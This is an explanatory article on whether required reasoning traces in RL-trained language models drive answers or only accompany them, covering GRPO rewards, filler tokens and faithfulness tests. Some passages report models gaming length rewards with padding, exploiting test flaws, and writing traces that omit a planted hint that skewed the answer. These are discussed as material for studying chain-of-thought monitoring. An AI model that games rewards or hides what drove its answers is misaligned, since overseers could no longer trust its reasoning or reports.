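# Required visible reasoning in reinforcement learning: does it drive the answer or only accompany it?

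## How reinforcement learning comes to require written reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. On a mathematics problem, it can run to thousands of words of calculation, false starts and checking. Researchers first elicited traces by prompting. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was often enough, and it improved answers on complex tasks. Developers now train models to write traces. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and an update makes responses that passed more likely. Many RLVR setups add a reasoning requirement, which is a part of the prompt or reward that makes the trace compulsory or rewards the model for writing one.

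When a model gives a correct answer after a required reasoning trace, it may have worked out the answer in the trace, or it may have already settled on the answer and written the trace to fit it. What the training rewards helps explain why both are possible.

### From prompt to update

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning.

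Each training step begins with 32 questions that have known answers. The model writes 16 responses to each, which differ because its choice of words is partly random. A rule-based checker scores every response. For mathematics, it compares the final answer, which the model has to put in a set place such as a box, with the correct one. For programming, it runs the code against test cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes this as an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a checker exists, but they don't show which step of the trace led to success. Process rewards help with this by scoring the intermediate steps, though they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. DeepSeek kept learned reward models of either kind out of its reasoning tasks because it had found that, in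 large-scale training, models learn to score well on them without doing the task.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns the scores into an update. The algorithm grades each response against the others written for the same question. If the $G$ responses in a group score $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then response $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

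The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. To limit the change, GRPO computes the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and doesn't count any gain from pushing that ratio outside a set range. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps.

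A single number therefore applies to the whole response. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) used a version of GRPO to train models that answer questions about charts. This version gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, whether it belongs to the trace or to the answer, so training reinforces or discourages a decisive step and a useless one alike when they appear in the same response.

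### The forms a requirement takes

The mildest way to require written reasoning is a prompt template. DeepSeek's template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, with the reasoning in "think" tags and the answer in "answer" tags. According to *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), most reasoning models have since followed this layout. A template can also leave the model less choice. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), the program wrote the opening "think" tag, so the model's first word was already part of the reasoning.

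DeepSeek used a format reward to train the model to put its reasoning inside the required tags, and gave it the same weight as the accuracy reward. Yet DeepSeek's report also says that the reward signal depends solely on correct final answers, with no constraint on the reasoning process. These two statements are consistent only if "constraint" means a constraint on content. DeepSeek wanted to see what training would produce by itself, so it fixed the structure of the reasoning and left the content to the model.

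Other definitions specify what counts as compliance. In *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the format reward is 1 only when a response consists of a single non-empty reasoning block followed by a single answer block. A one-word reasoning block would meet this rule. The format reward has a weight of 0.2 in the total, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The paper's main subject is a further reward, for answers that depend on the trace. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a steeper scale in their baseline, giving 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for a response from which the checker could not extract an answer.

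Models learn the format quickly. Sinha and colleagues report that their format reward reached its maximum very early in training and hardly moved afterwards. From then on, it adds the same amount to every response in a group, so it cancels out of the advantage. It still penalizes a response that drops the tags, but it no longer influences what the model writes between them.

Length terms go further than requiring a non-empty reasoning block. A pure length reward rises with the number of reasoning tokens, but designers usually add conditions. The "cosine reward" in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) penalises long wrong responses less than short wrong ones, and rewards short correct responses more than long correct ones. This is meant to make the model keep working when it is unlikely to be right and save computation when it is likely to be.

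Chart-RVR instead gives a response 1 if it is between 150 and 400 tokens long and 0 otherwise, which makes acceptable length worth as much as a correct answer. Some of the smaller models met the target by adding blank lines or repeating steps. Sinha and colleagues responded by giving partial credit from 100 tokens upward and no credit to a response with more than five line breaks in a row. Chart-RVR also scores the content of the trace by comparing it with a reference explanation, so it does much more than require written reasoning.

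A minimum-length penalty works from below. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried one after traces had shrunk to about ten tokens in some of their experiments. For a trace $z$ of $|z|$ tokens and a threshold $l_0$, the extra reward is

$$R_l(z) = r \cdot \min\{|z| - l_0,\ 0\}$$

With a threshold of 300 tokens, a trace of 220 tokens loses $80r$ in reward, and a trace of 300 or more loses nothing. The thresholds tested ranged from 100 to 500 tokens. The penalty per missing token, $r$, was set to the reward the model had gained while its traces shrank, divided by the number of tokens by which they shrank, so that the penalty roughly offset the benefit of writing less.

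Many length terms instead encourage shorter reasoning and are not requirements. Yan and colleagues give a higher reward to correct answers that take fewer rounds of reasoning. The method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cut one small model's average response from 9,988 tokens to 4,367 across six benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. More than half of that model's text was unnecessary, at least after retraining, which is some reason to doubt that length measures how much a trace contributes to the answer.

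### Why developers want the reasoning in view

The first reason is accuracy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work, that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer. This result compares the model only with earlier versions of itself, so it does not show how well a model would have done after the same training without written reasoning.

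Visible reasoning doesn't always help, either. Sinha and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter model on ChartQA, a standard test of chart reading. It got 82.0% of questions right when answering directly, 41.8% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 73.1% with a more structured prompt. They still wanted the model to show its reasoning, because people are unlikely to adopt a system that cannot explain its answers. Their training raised accuracy with reasoning to 84.6% on ChartQA, but on another test, PlotQA, the trained model stayed slightly below direct answering.

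The second reason is oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that traces offer a rare chance to catch misbehaviour early. A monitor, usually another model, reads the trace and flags suspicious cases, which people or software can block or review. Models that exploit flaws in a test have often written in the trace that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

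Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect traces to be informative. The first is necessity, which follows from how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, works. For each token, it passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads as input. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity less robust than necessity, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the monitoring success so far depends on each.

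The argument by Korbak and colleagues also depends on not rewarding or penalizing the content of the trace. If the reward depends only on the answer, training shapes the trace only through its contribution to that answer, much as it shapes the model's internal activations. The trace can then contain things that training would penalize in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues warn that this is fragile. Rewarding traces for style or brevity could make them less revealing, more reinforcement learning could push them away from readable language, and new architectures might not need written steps at all.

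The oversight argument does not fit a reasoning requirement well. The requirement produces a trace on every question, including easy ones, but a model needs to write out its reasoning only when the task is too hard to do otherwise. On easy questions, the argument depends entirely on the model's propensity to put its actual reasoning in the trace anyway, and a format reward does not strengthen that propensity.

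### Four properties of a trace

Discussions of these models often conflate four properties of a trace. A trace may be present, which is all that a format reward checks. The answer may depend on it, so that different content would have led to a different answer. The trace may be faithful, giving a complete account of what decided the answer. And it may be monitorable, meaning useful for detecting what the model is doing. Some authors treat dependence as part of faithfulness, but an answer can depend on a trace that gives an incomplete account of what decided it.

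In an invented example, the question is 14 × 12 − 20, and the correct answer is 148. In the last two rows of the table, the prompt also contains a stray note giving a wrong answer, 158.

| What produced the answer | Trace | Answer depends on trace? | Faithful? | Useful to a monitor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model multiplies in writing, then subtracts from the written product | 14 × 12 = 168; 168 − 20 = 148 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
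| The model recalls 148 from its training data | 14 × 12 = 168; 168 − 20 = 148 | No | No | Only for checking the sum |
| The note skews the written product, and the model subtracts from that | 14 × 12 = 178; 178 − 20 = 158 | Yes | No | Partly: the error is visible, its cause is not |
| The model copies the note, and would do so without a trace | The note gives 158, so the answer is 158 | No | Yes | Yes |

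All four traces are present and would receive a format reward. The first two are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by reading. The third shows that dependence doesn't guarantee honesty, since the answer follows from the written working but the working omits the influence that skewed it. In the last row, a monitor can learn exactly what happened from the copied note, even though the note made no difference to the answer.

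Something close to the case in the third row has happened in practice. In the CRoS paper, Yu and colleagues asked models for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, which is 0.234375, and planted a false answer of 0.24609375 in the question's metadata. One model, which had answered correctly without the hint, wrote the correct expression, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave the planted number as its value. The trace contained no mention of the hint. We can't tell from the text alone whether that false line led to the wrong answer or only made it look justified.

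### Why order on the page is weak evidence

Reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily produce it, because the developer chose that order. A model that had already fixed its answer would still have to fill the "think" block first, because the template requires it and the reward may depend on it. The model has also processed the entire question through all its layers before it writes the first word of the trace. The chart model scored 82% without any trace, so this processing is enough for some questions.

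A trace can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer, because later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. Testing whether it did influence the answer requires holding the question fixed, changing or removing part of the trace, and seeing whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms of probability. If the answer $y$ is independent of the trace $t$ given the question $q$, written $y \perp t \mid q$, then the trace plays no causal part, however sound it looks. Checking the final answer, checking the tags or counting the tokens cannot detect this.

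## What the reward predicts

Training can favour useful reasoning only if useful reasoning earns more reward. Suppose a model reads a question $q$, writes a trace $z$ and then gives an answer $a$. Most of the setups described so far pay it

$$R = C(q, a) + \lambda_F\, F(z, a) + \lambda_L\, L(|z|)$$

The correctness term $C$ and the format term $F$ are each 1 or 0, and the length term $L$ depends on the number of tokens in the trace, $|z|$. The weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_L$ set how much format and length count relative to correctness, and $\lambda_L$ is 0 in a setup without a length reward.

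None of these terms depends on the content of the trace. If its words were replaced with the same number of unrelated words and the answer stayed the same, the reward would not change. Content can still earn reward indirectly by making a right answer more likely, so the prediction depends on how much it raises that likelihood.

### A group of four responses

In this example, the format weight is 0.2, as in CRoS, and the reward has no length term. A model writes four responses to one question. "Filler" here means text unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots.

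| Response | Correctness | Format | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful reasoning, right answer | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.3 | +0.73 |
| Filler, right answer | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.3 | +0.73 |
| No reasoning, right answer | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.24 |
| Filler, wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.70 |

The mean reward is 0.9. GRPO reinforces the filler and the useful reasoning equally, reinforces the bare answer less, and discourages only the wrong response.

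The format term can affect training more than its small weight suggests. If all four responses to an easier question are right but one has no trace, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0. The response without a trace falls 0.15 below the mean, and dividing by the group's standard deviation of only 0.087 gives it an advantage of −1.73. This is about the same as the penalty for a wrong answer in the first group.

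*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out that, for large groups and a pass-or-fail reward, the division makes GRPO weight an improvement on a question with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 95%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division and uses the plain difference from the mean. Under Dr. GRPO, the bare answer loses 0.15 and the wrong answer 0.7, so the choice of algorithm affects how strongly a requirement acts on easy questions.

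Response length also affects the update, even when the reward doesn't include it. The GRPO formula in *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) averages the update over the tokens of each response, which the paper describes as a guard against length bias. But padding a wrong response then dilutes its penalty, because each token in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens.

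### Why difficulty matters

Filler did as well as useful reasoning in the table because both came before a right answer. Over many samples, the expected reward depends on how often each comes before a right answer. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with either, the expected reward is 1.15 for both, so the reward doesn't favour useful reasoning. On a harder question, the model might succeed 80% of the time with useful reasoning and 20% with filler. The expected rewards are then 1.0 and 0.4, so rewarding correctness is enough to favour useful reasoning.

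Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this for GRPO with a reward that checks only the answer. They divide traces into correct ones, meaning logically accurate and complete, and incorrect ones. Let $p_c$ be the share of correct traces, $\alpha$ the success rate after a correct trace and $\beta$ the success rate after an incorrect one. With a large group, the expected advantages approach

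$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The algebra holds for any two kinds of trace, so useful reasoning and filler can take the places of correct and incorrect. If the model writes them equally often, the hard question gives useful reasoning an expected advantage of +0.6 and filler −0.6. On the easy question both are zero. If only one trace in ten is useful, each useful trace on the hard question gets about +1.23, so training can pick up a rare habit quickly.

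Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ and conclude that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. The assumption is weakest on easy questions. It can also hold when the answer doesn't come from the trace. A model might settle on an answer internally and then write a derivation to match, with sound derivations for right answers and strained ones for wrong answers. Training would then favour sound traces even though no answer depended on its trace.

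Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, using a second model to judge the traces. They counted a question as solved only if at least one response had both a right answer and a correct trace. The trained model solved more questions at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This is good evidence that traces become sounder, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on them, because a sound trace can still be post-hoc.

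A reasoning requirement should therefore produce performative text where the model can already answer directly, and causal reasoning where the task needs written intermediate steps. The prediction is stronger for hard tasks, because there the reward reinforces useful content. On easy tasks, the format term requires text but its content doesn't affect the reward, so performative reasoning is neither penalized nor favored. Researchers who read models' internal activations have since found a similar split by difficulty.

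A length reward can change the prediction for hard questions. Chart-RVR gave acceptable length the same weight as a right answer. Under that weighting, ignoring the format term, long filler on the hard question would earn 1.2 on average, while useful reasoning too short to qualify for the length reward would earn 0.8. Filler earns more whenever its extra length reward exceeds the gap in success rates. Reasoning that is both long and useful would earn 1.8, so a model that sometimes writes it should still learn to favor it, but a model that rarely does could learn to write filler first.

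### When training selects thinking without a requirement

So far the format term has guaranteed that a trace exists. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when training would produce thinking without that term. "Model-free" means that the agent learns from rewards without building a model of its environment.

The formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that moves between states by its actions and collects rewards. It adds a thought state, $\tau$, and thought actions, which change $\tau$ but earn no reward and don't affect the outside world. For a language model, the thought state is the trace so far, thought actions are the tokens that extend it, and answer tokens are ordinary actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

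If an agent can learn any rule from situations to actions, its optimal policy never thinks. If it thought for $k$ steps before acting, it could instead take the same action immediately and avoid shrinking the reward by $\gamma^k$. A transformer can't learn every such rule because it has a fixed number of layers, so hard problems may still need written steps.

Training starts from an imperfect policy, though, and the second result covers that case. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealized method that repeatedly changes each choice to the one with the highest value under the agent's current behaviour. If $v(s, \tau)$ is the expected return from state $s$ with thought state $\tau$, the method switches from acting to a thought that leads to $\tau'$ only if

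$$v(s, \tau') > v(s, \tau)$$

The gain from thinking also has to outweigh the discount for the delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single step of thought, the expected return on the hard question is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for thinking and 0.2 for answering at once, so the agent thinks. On the easy question it is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for thinking and 0.95 for answering at once, so the agent answers. A format reward of 0.2 breaks the assumption that thoughts receive no reward. It raises the return for thinking on the easy question to 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, so in this example the requirement alone makes the agent think, even though thinking doesn't improve its answer.

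In Hanna and Corrado's illustration, an agent walks along a corridor of ten positions towards a goal. Under its initial policy, it walks the wrong way in one thought state and the right way in the other. After one round of policy iteration, it first switches thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer thinks when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never thinks. Thinking disappears here because it delays the reward, and discounting makes a delayed reward worth less. The GRPO formula has no discount, so it does not penalize unneeded thinking in this way.

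Hanna and Corrado also tested whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge. They asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. No model got more than 7.2% right when answering directly. When the prompt included the partial sums, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%, and one seven-billion-parameter model rose from about 5% to 96%. This shows that a good thought state greatly improves accuracy on this task. But the prompt left the models only a single addition to do. A model in training would have to produce the partial sums itself, so the figures are closer to an upper bound on the benefit than to an estimate of it.

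The argument so far makes three assumptions that are not quite right: that filler contributes nothing to the answer, that each question is a separate case, and that every kind of trace is equally easy for the model to write.

### Extra tokens as extra computation

A transformer computes at every token position, including positions that hold only a dot, and later positions can use the results. A reasoning trace might therefore help the model answer through the computation its tokens allow, whatever words it contains.

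*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced traces with rows of dots to test whether models could do reasoning that the trace doesn't show. Better answers with dots would suggest that they could, but the commercial models of that time did not improve. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that the transformer architecture allows it. They trained small transformers from scratch on a problem called 3SUM, in which the model is given a list of short digit sequences and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries and counting 10 as 0. On lists of 12, accuracy was 100% with dots before the answer and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

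The dots help because the work divides into independent pieces. Each dot position can add one pair, and a later layer can check all the sums against the list. Training on dots alone didn't teach models to do this. Accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. To benefit from the dots, the models needed demonstrations whose written steps didn't depend on each other. When each step used the result of an earlier one, as in most reasoning people write out, eight of nine training runs produced no benefit from dots.

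Dots also have a theoretical limit. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding any reasonable number of dots doesn't change this, while a long enough chain of written results can let the transformer solve problems outside that class. Dots allow more parallel computation, but they can't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first.

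Large models now gain from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations with nonsense variable names and made it answer immediately. Filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler before the question didn't help on their tasks, and scrambled filler sequences helped less than orderly ones.

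To test whether the answer depended on the computation at the filler positions, the researchers paired questions that differed in one intermediate value and copied the stored activations at those positions from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question the activations came from rose from 236th to 15th among the model's candidates. The copying changed the model's answer in about 35% of pairs, but it produced the answer to that source question in only 6%. The filler positions clearly contribute to the answer, and the model clearly has other ways to reach it.

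Brauer and colleagues also found a gain in a reasoning-trained model. With its normal reasoning switched off, Kimi K2.5 scored 28.7% on the equations. When it first wrote out 25 counting tokens itself, it scored 45.8% on the attempts where it complied. They leave open whether reinforcement learning for reasoning changes this hidden computation when a model is free to reason in words.

Filler text before the answer improves accuracy in only some models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) put a count from 1 to 100 before the answer in 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, while several other models gained nothing or got slightly worse. In one zero-shot multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the experimenters prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question.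 Extra computation on the problem can't explain that benefit. The filler may instead have changed how the model spread its attention or where the answer fell in the text.

Of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, the one on training is the most relevant to a reasoning requirement. They let Qwen3-235B write its own filler and rewarded only right answers. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 training steps on lists of colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts was about one percentage point higher with filler than without, and no advantage from filler lasted at test time. Filler also helped much less than ordinary written reasoning did on the same problems.

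Filler therefore narrows the predicted gap but does not close it. If filler raised success on the hard question from 20% to 30%, useful reasoning would still lead by 50 points and training would still favour it. But on a task where extra computation is enough by itself, requiring visible reasoning could raise accuracy even if the wording of the trace made no difference. Deleting such a trace would lower accuracy, so an experimenter who only deleted text would mistake it for causal reasoning. Replacing the trace with other text of the same length would be a better test.

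### Habits that carry over between tasks

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes its behaviour on others. Suppose half of the training questions are like the hard one above and half are like the easy one. The reward favours useful written working on the hard questions and doesn't discourage it on the easy ones. The model could therefore learn to do its working in writing generally, even on questions that don't need it.

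*Physics of RL*, a post built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more diverse training favours a general strategy, reasoning about how to obtain reward, over behaviours that score well without that reasoning. The parallel with written working is loose, since a model can have a general habit of calculating without thinking about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which is the kind of evidence the carry-over argument needs.

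Even if the habit does carry over, the model might have learned only to write out its working, or it might have learned to take its answer from that working. If it takes its answer from the working on easy questions too, changing a step would change the answer, and the prediction for easy questions would be wrong. If only the writing carries over, the model would write neat calculations on easy questions for answers it had already reached. Both habits succeed 95% of the time on the easy question, so the reward does not favor either one.

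### What pretraining makes easy to write

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the result as "rich-get-richer" because a behaviour's starting frequency shapes how far training amplifies it. The starting point mattered a lot when Hanna and Corrado trained agents to visit two opposite corners of a grid in order. One pretrained agent could emit signals that pretraining had linked to each corner, though they had no effect on the grid. It learned much faster than a pretrained agent without the signals. Agents that started from scratch never learned the task, with or without signals.

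Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, followed the process in small transformers. The task was parity, here the product of 50 numbers that are each 1 or −1. A quarter of the pretraining examples wrote out the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the models were almost always right when they wrote out the running products, but could only guess when they answered directly. Because short answers were more common, a model's most likely response was a guess, and these responses were right about 50% of the time.

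The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward only for the final answer. Accuracy rose quickly to about 100%, and responses grew from one token to 50. Suppose training simply imitated the correct responses and discarded the rest. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time, so each round would double the ratio of long to short. A 25% share of long responses would become 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Rewarding correctness was enough to select for written steps without a format or length reward, which matches the prediction for hard problems.

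But the pretraining data contained no long filler, so the experiment compared useful working only with guessing. It doesn't show that rewarding correct answers would favour useful working over idle text of the same length. Tsilivis and colleagues argue that internet text probably resembles their mixture, with correct and detailed solutions present but perhaps rare. If so, a language model that has to put something between a maths question and its answer may well write relevant working from the start, because that is the most likely text there. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy would help keep the working relevant.

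Pretraining therefore makes obvious filler unlikely, even on easy questions where it would not lower the reward. The trace would probably contain sensible, correct steps, whether or not the answer depended on them.

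## Experiments that cut the reasoning short or alter it

Researchers can't tell by reading a trace whether the answer depended on it. Instead, they stop the trace early, change part of it, or have the model rewrite it from some point, and then check whether the answer changes.

### Early answering

Early answering is the simplest of these experiments. The researcher lets the model write a full trace and records its final answer, then cuts the trace after the first sentence and prompts the model to answer immediately. The researcher repeats this with a cut after each later sentence, and once with no trace at all. Using many questions, the researcher plots a curve of how often the early answers match the final ones against the share of the trace the model was given. If the curve starts high, the model usually reaches the same answer without most of its trace.

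Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic describe this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned with human feedback. It wrote a trace only because the prompt told it to think step by step, so the experiment did not directly test a reasoning requirement in training. The model wrote 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, and the traces averaged only four sentences. Lanham and colleagues summarised each task's curve by the area between the curve and 100%. An area of 0 would mean that no cut changed the answer. The table also gives the area from a companion test, in which they inserted a mistake into the trace instead of cutting it.

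| Task | Area, early answering | Area, planted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
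| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks, which the model could mostly do without it. A gain in accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring dependence directly, because a model can depend on the trace without getting more answers right. LogiQA has the second-largest area but almost no gain in accuracy, so the trace must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

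Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when given a trace, compared with answering without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems, whose difficulty they set by varying the count of numbers from 2 to 16, the trace had less effect for larger models and on easier sums. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeats the size comparison on other model families, and its title gives the natural objection that a capable model can look unfaithful on this test merely because it can answer correctly without a trace.

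### Changing the text

Lanham and colleagues also altered the reasoning instead of cutting it short. They had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace to include an error, then let the assistant continue from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. When the trace said 20% instead of 24%, the assistant worked out 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the options was 6%, so it picked 4.67%. Ranked by how often a mistake changed the answer, the tasks came out in almost the same order as with early answering.

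In another test, rewording the traces hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the model was not passing itself information through its choice of words. Rows of dots had not helped this model either, so its gains probably came from what the sentences meant.

Researchers who plant mistakes in a trace can misjudge which part of it matters. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open models the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each solution ended with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted just the answer line and then corrupted the last third, accuracy fell by only 4 points. The last third had looked decisive mainly because it contained the answer.

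When Garcia put a wrong answer line after correct reasoning, models with about seven billion parameters almost never answered correctly, but a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. These results concern how models read a finished solution. When the models wrote their own, fewer than 5% of final answers were fixed early, so copying the last line doesn't imply that a model had fixed its answer before it started writing. Garcia recommends three controls: measuring how often the model succeeds from the question alone, checking where the text states the answer, and corrupting each part of the trace in turn.

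The effect isn't universal. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), deleting the sentences that declared an answer made little or no difference, and accuracy fell smoothly as the experimenters removed more of the ending. How much a model copies seems to depend on the model and the form of the text, so it is worth running Garcia's controls each time.

### Scoring a whole trace

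In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues turned early answering into a score, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has the question and only the first $k$ tokens. Then $p_T$ is the probability with the full trace, and

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

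JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the final answer or anything else. Writing $m$ for the average of $p_k$ and $p_T$, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$,

$$\text{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(p_k) + H(p_T)\right]$$

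This is 0 bits when the two probabilities are equal and 1 bit when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose an experimenter cuts two traces at four points, the last of which is the end of the trace.

| Share of trace kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trace: probability of final answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| First trace: divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
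| Second trace: probability of final answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 | |
| Second trace: divergence | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.26 |

In the first trace, the model's confidence in its answer was as high a quarter of the way through as at the end. In the second, its confidence started at 25%, the chance level for four options, and became high only in the last quarter. Even a model that guessed until the final token and then reached full confidence would score only about 0.55 on a four-option question, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. This makes scores hard to compare across tasks with different chances of guessing correctly.

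A CIR of 0 shows that the amount of this particular trace made no difference to the answer. It doesn't show that the answer depends only on the question, as Yu and colleagues conclude, because a trace with different content might still have changed it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes such a case, in a 2026 experiment that replayed one model version's reasoning to two others. On ten problems, both of the others answered correctly with no reasoning, but gave the trace's wrong answer every time it was replayed to them. The trace probably stated its wrong result, so it may have changed their answers through the copying that Garcia describes.

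The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete every exact copy of the answer from the trace $t$, which leaves $t'$. They then ask a strong second model, the verifier, for an answer twice, once with the question $q$ and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the verifier's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that is 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 when it is false,

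$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\,\right]$$

If the 148 is deleted from the trace "14 × 12 = 168; 168 − 20 = 148", a verifier can still finish the subtraction without seeing the question, so SR is 1. SR would still be 1 if the model had recalled 148 from its training data without using the written steps. SR tests whether a trace is complete enough to follow, which a post-hoc trace can be. A trace that only repeats the question can pass too, so Yu and colleagues built a stricter version that removes restatements of the question. In their training runs, rewarding only correct answers did not reliably raise either score, and they later tried using the scores as rewards.

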